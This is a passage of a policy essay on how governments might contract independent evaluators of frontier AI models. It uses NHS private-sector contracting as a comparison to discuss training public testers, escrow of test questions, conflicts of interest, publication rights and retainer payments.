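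Contracts can also require evaluators to train public staff. The cataract clinics had a duty to offer training, but it achieved little while nobody organised it. In 2025 the NHS and private hospitals were still promising to make training in the private sector consistent, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS partnership with independent sector key to cutting waiting lists*. An AI evaluation contract should therefore specify how many public testers will join each project and who will arrange it, and should hold back some of the fee until those testers have taken part.

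Handing over methods is harder, because an evaluator's private test questions may be the reason it wins contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that other auditors be able to reproduce the key steps of an audit, except for techniques unique to one auditor. But a government would need those techniques if the firm collapsed. The firm could deposit its questions and software with a third party, which would release them only for a re-test or if the firm failed. Firms would probably charge more for this, and every extra copy makes it more likely that the questions leak and a developer trains its model on them.

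### Conflicts of interest and the right to publish

A developer may be too harsh or too lenient towards a competitor, so it should never be the only judge of that competitor's model. An independent evaluator should test the same model and submit its report before seeing the developer's. The government would pay for two tests, but it would learn from any disagreement between the results.

Individual testers can have conflicts of interest too. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who owns shares in the tested company, or whose immediate family does. *Frontier AI Auditing* would apply that ban only to lead auditors and make everyone else disclose their shares, because so many frontier AI experts own shares that a complete ban might leave too few people to do the work. The looser rule seems reasonable for narrow jobs whose results others can check, such as reproducing a jailbreak. It is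 riskier for anyone who helps decide whether the search for dangers was thorough.

Financial auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. A specialist AI evaluator would find it hard to keep every client below that share because there are so few developers to work for. Public funding would remove its dependence on developers, but the evaluator might then depend on one ministry and hesitate to embarrass it.

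A right to publish protects evaluators from both kinds of pressure. The contract could let the evaluator release a summary 30 days after delivering its report, whatever the result. The developer could correct errors and ask for trade secrets to be left out, but an arbitrator would decide what to remove. In Kalkar and colleagues' version, the company and the oversight body see everything, while the public gets a statement of the evaluation's scope, conclusions and limits. Instructions for making a weapon would stay secret.

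Another proposed term would count "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. The main drawback of these terms is that a developer opposed to the publication clause can refuse to provide its model if testing is voluntary. The clause is therefore most useful to a government that can compel testing.

### Paying evaluators to be ready

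The first private surgical centres received the agreed payments even when patients did not come. A government could avoid this by paying only for tests that take place. But an evaluator may have to hire a virologist months before it knows whether a developer will provide the model, and few firms would do so without some promise of income.

The NHS has the same difficulty now that it no longer guarantees volumes. The law firm Blake Morgan points out in *The role of the independent sector in the governments plans* that a private provider can win a contract with little assurance of getting patients, which does not encourage it to build new capacity. The 2025 agreement encourages longer contracts for this reason.

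A compromise is to guarantee payment for people's time instead of for particular tests. Suppose a government hires a team for a year to test 12 unreleased models, and developers withhold four of them. Under a guarantee like the surgical centres', the government would pay for 12 tests and get eight. If it had bought the team's time, it could use the remaining third of the year to repeat other evaluators' tests, examine models with public weights or build harder tests. Officials would need to have that work ready, and it would have to suit the team's skills, since a virologist could not test models for hacking ability. The guarantee should therefore cover only as many specialists as the government could keep busy even if developers withheld models.
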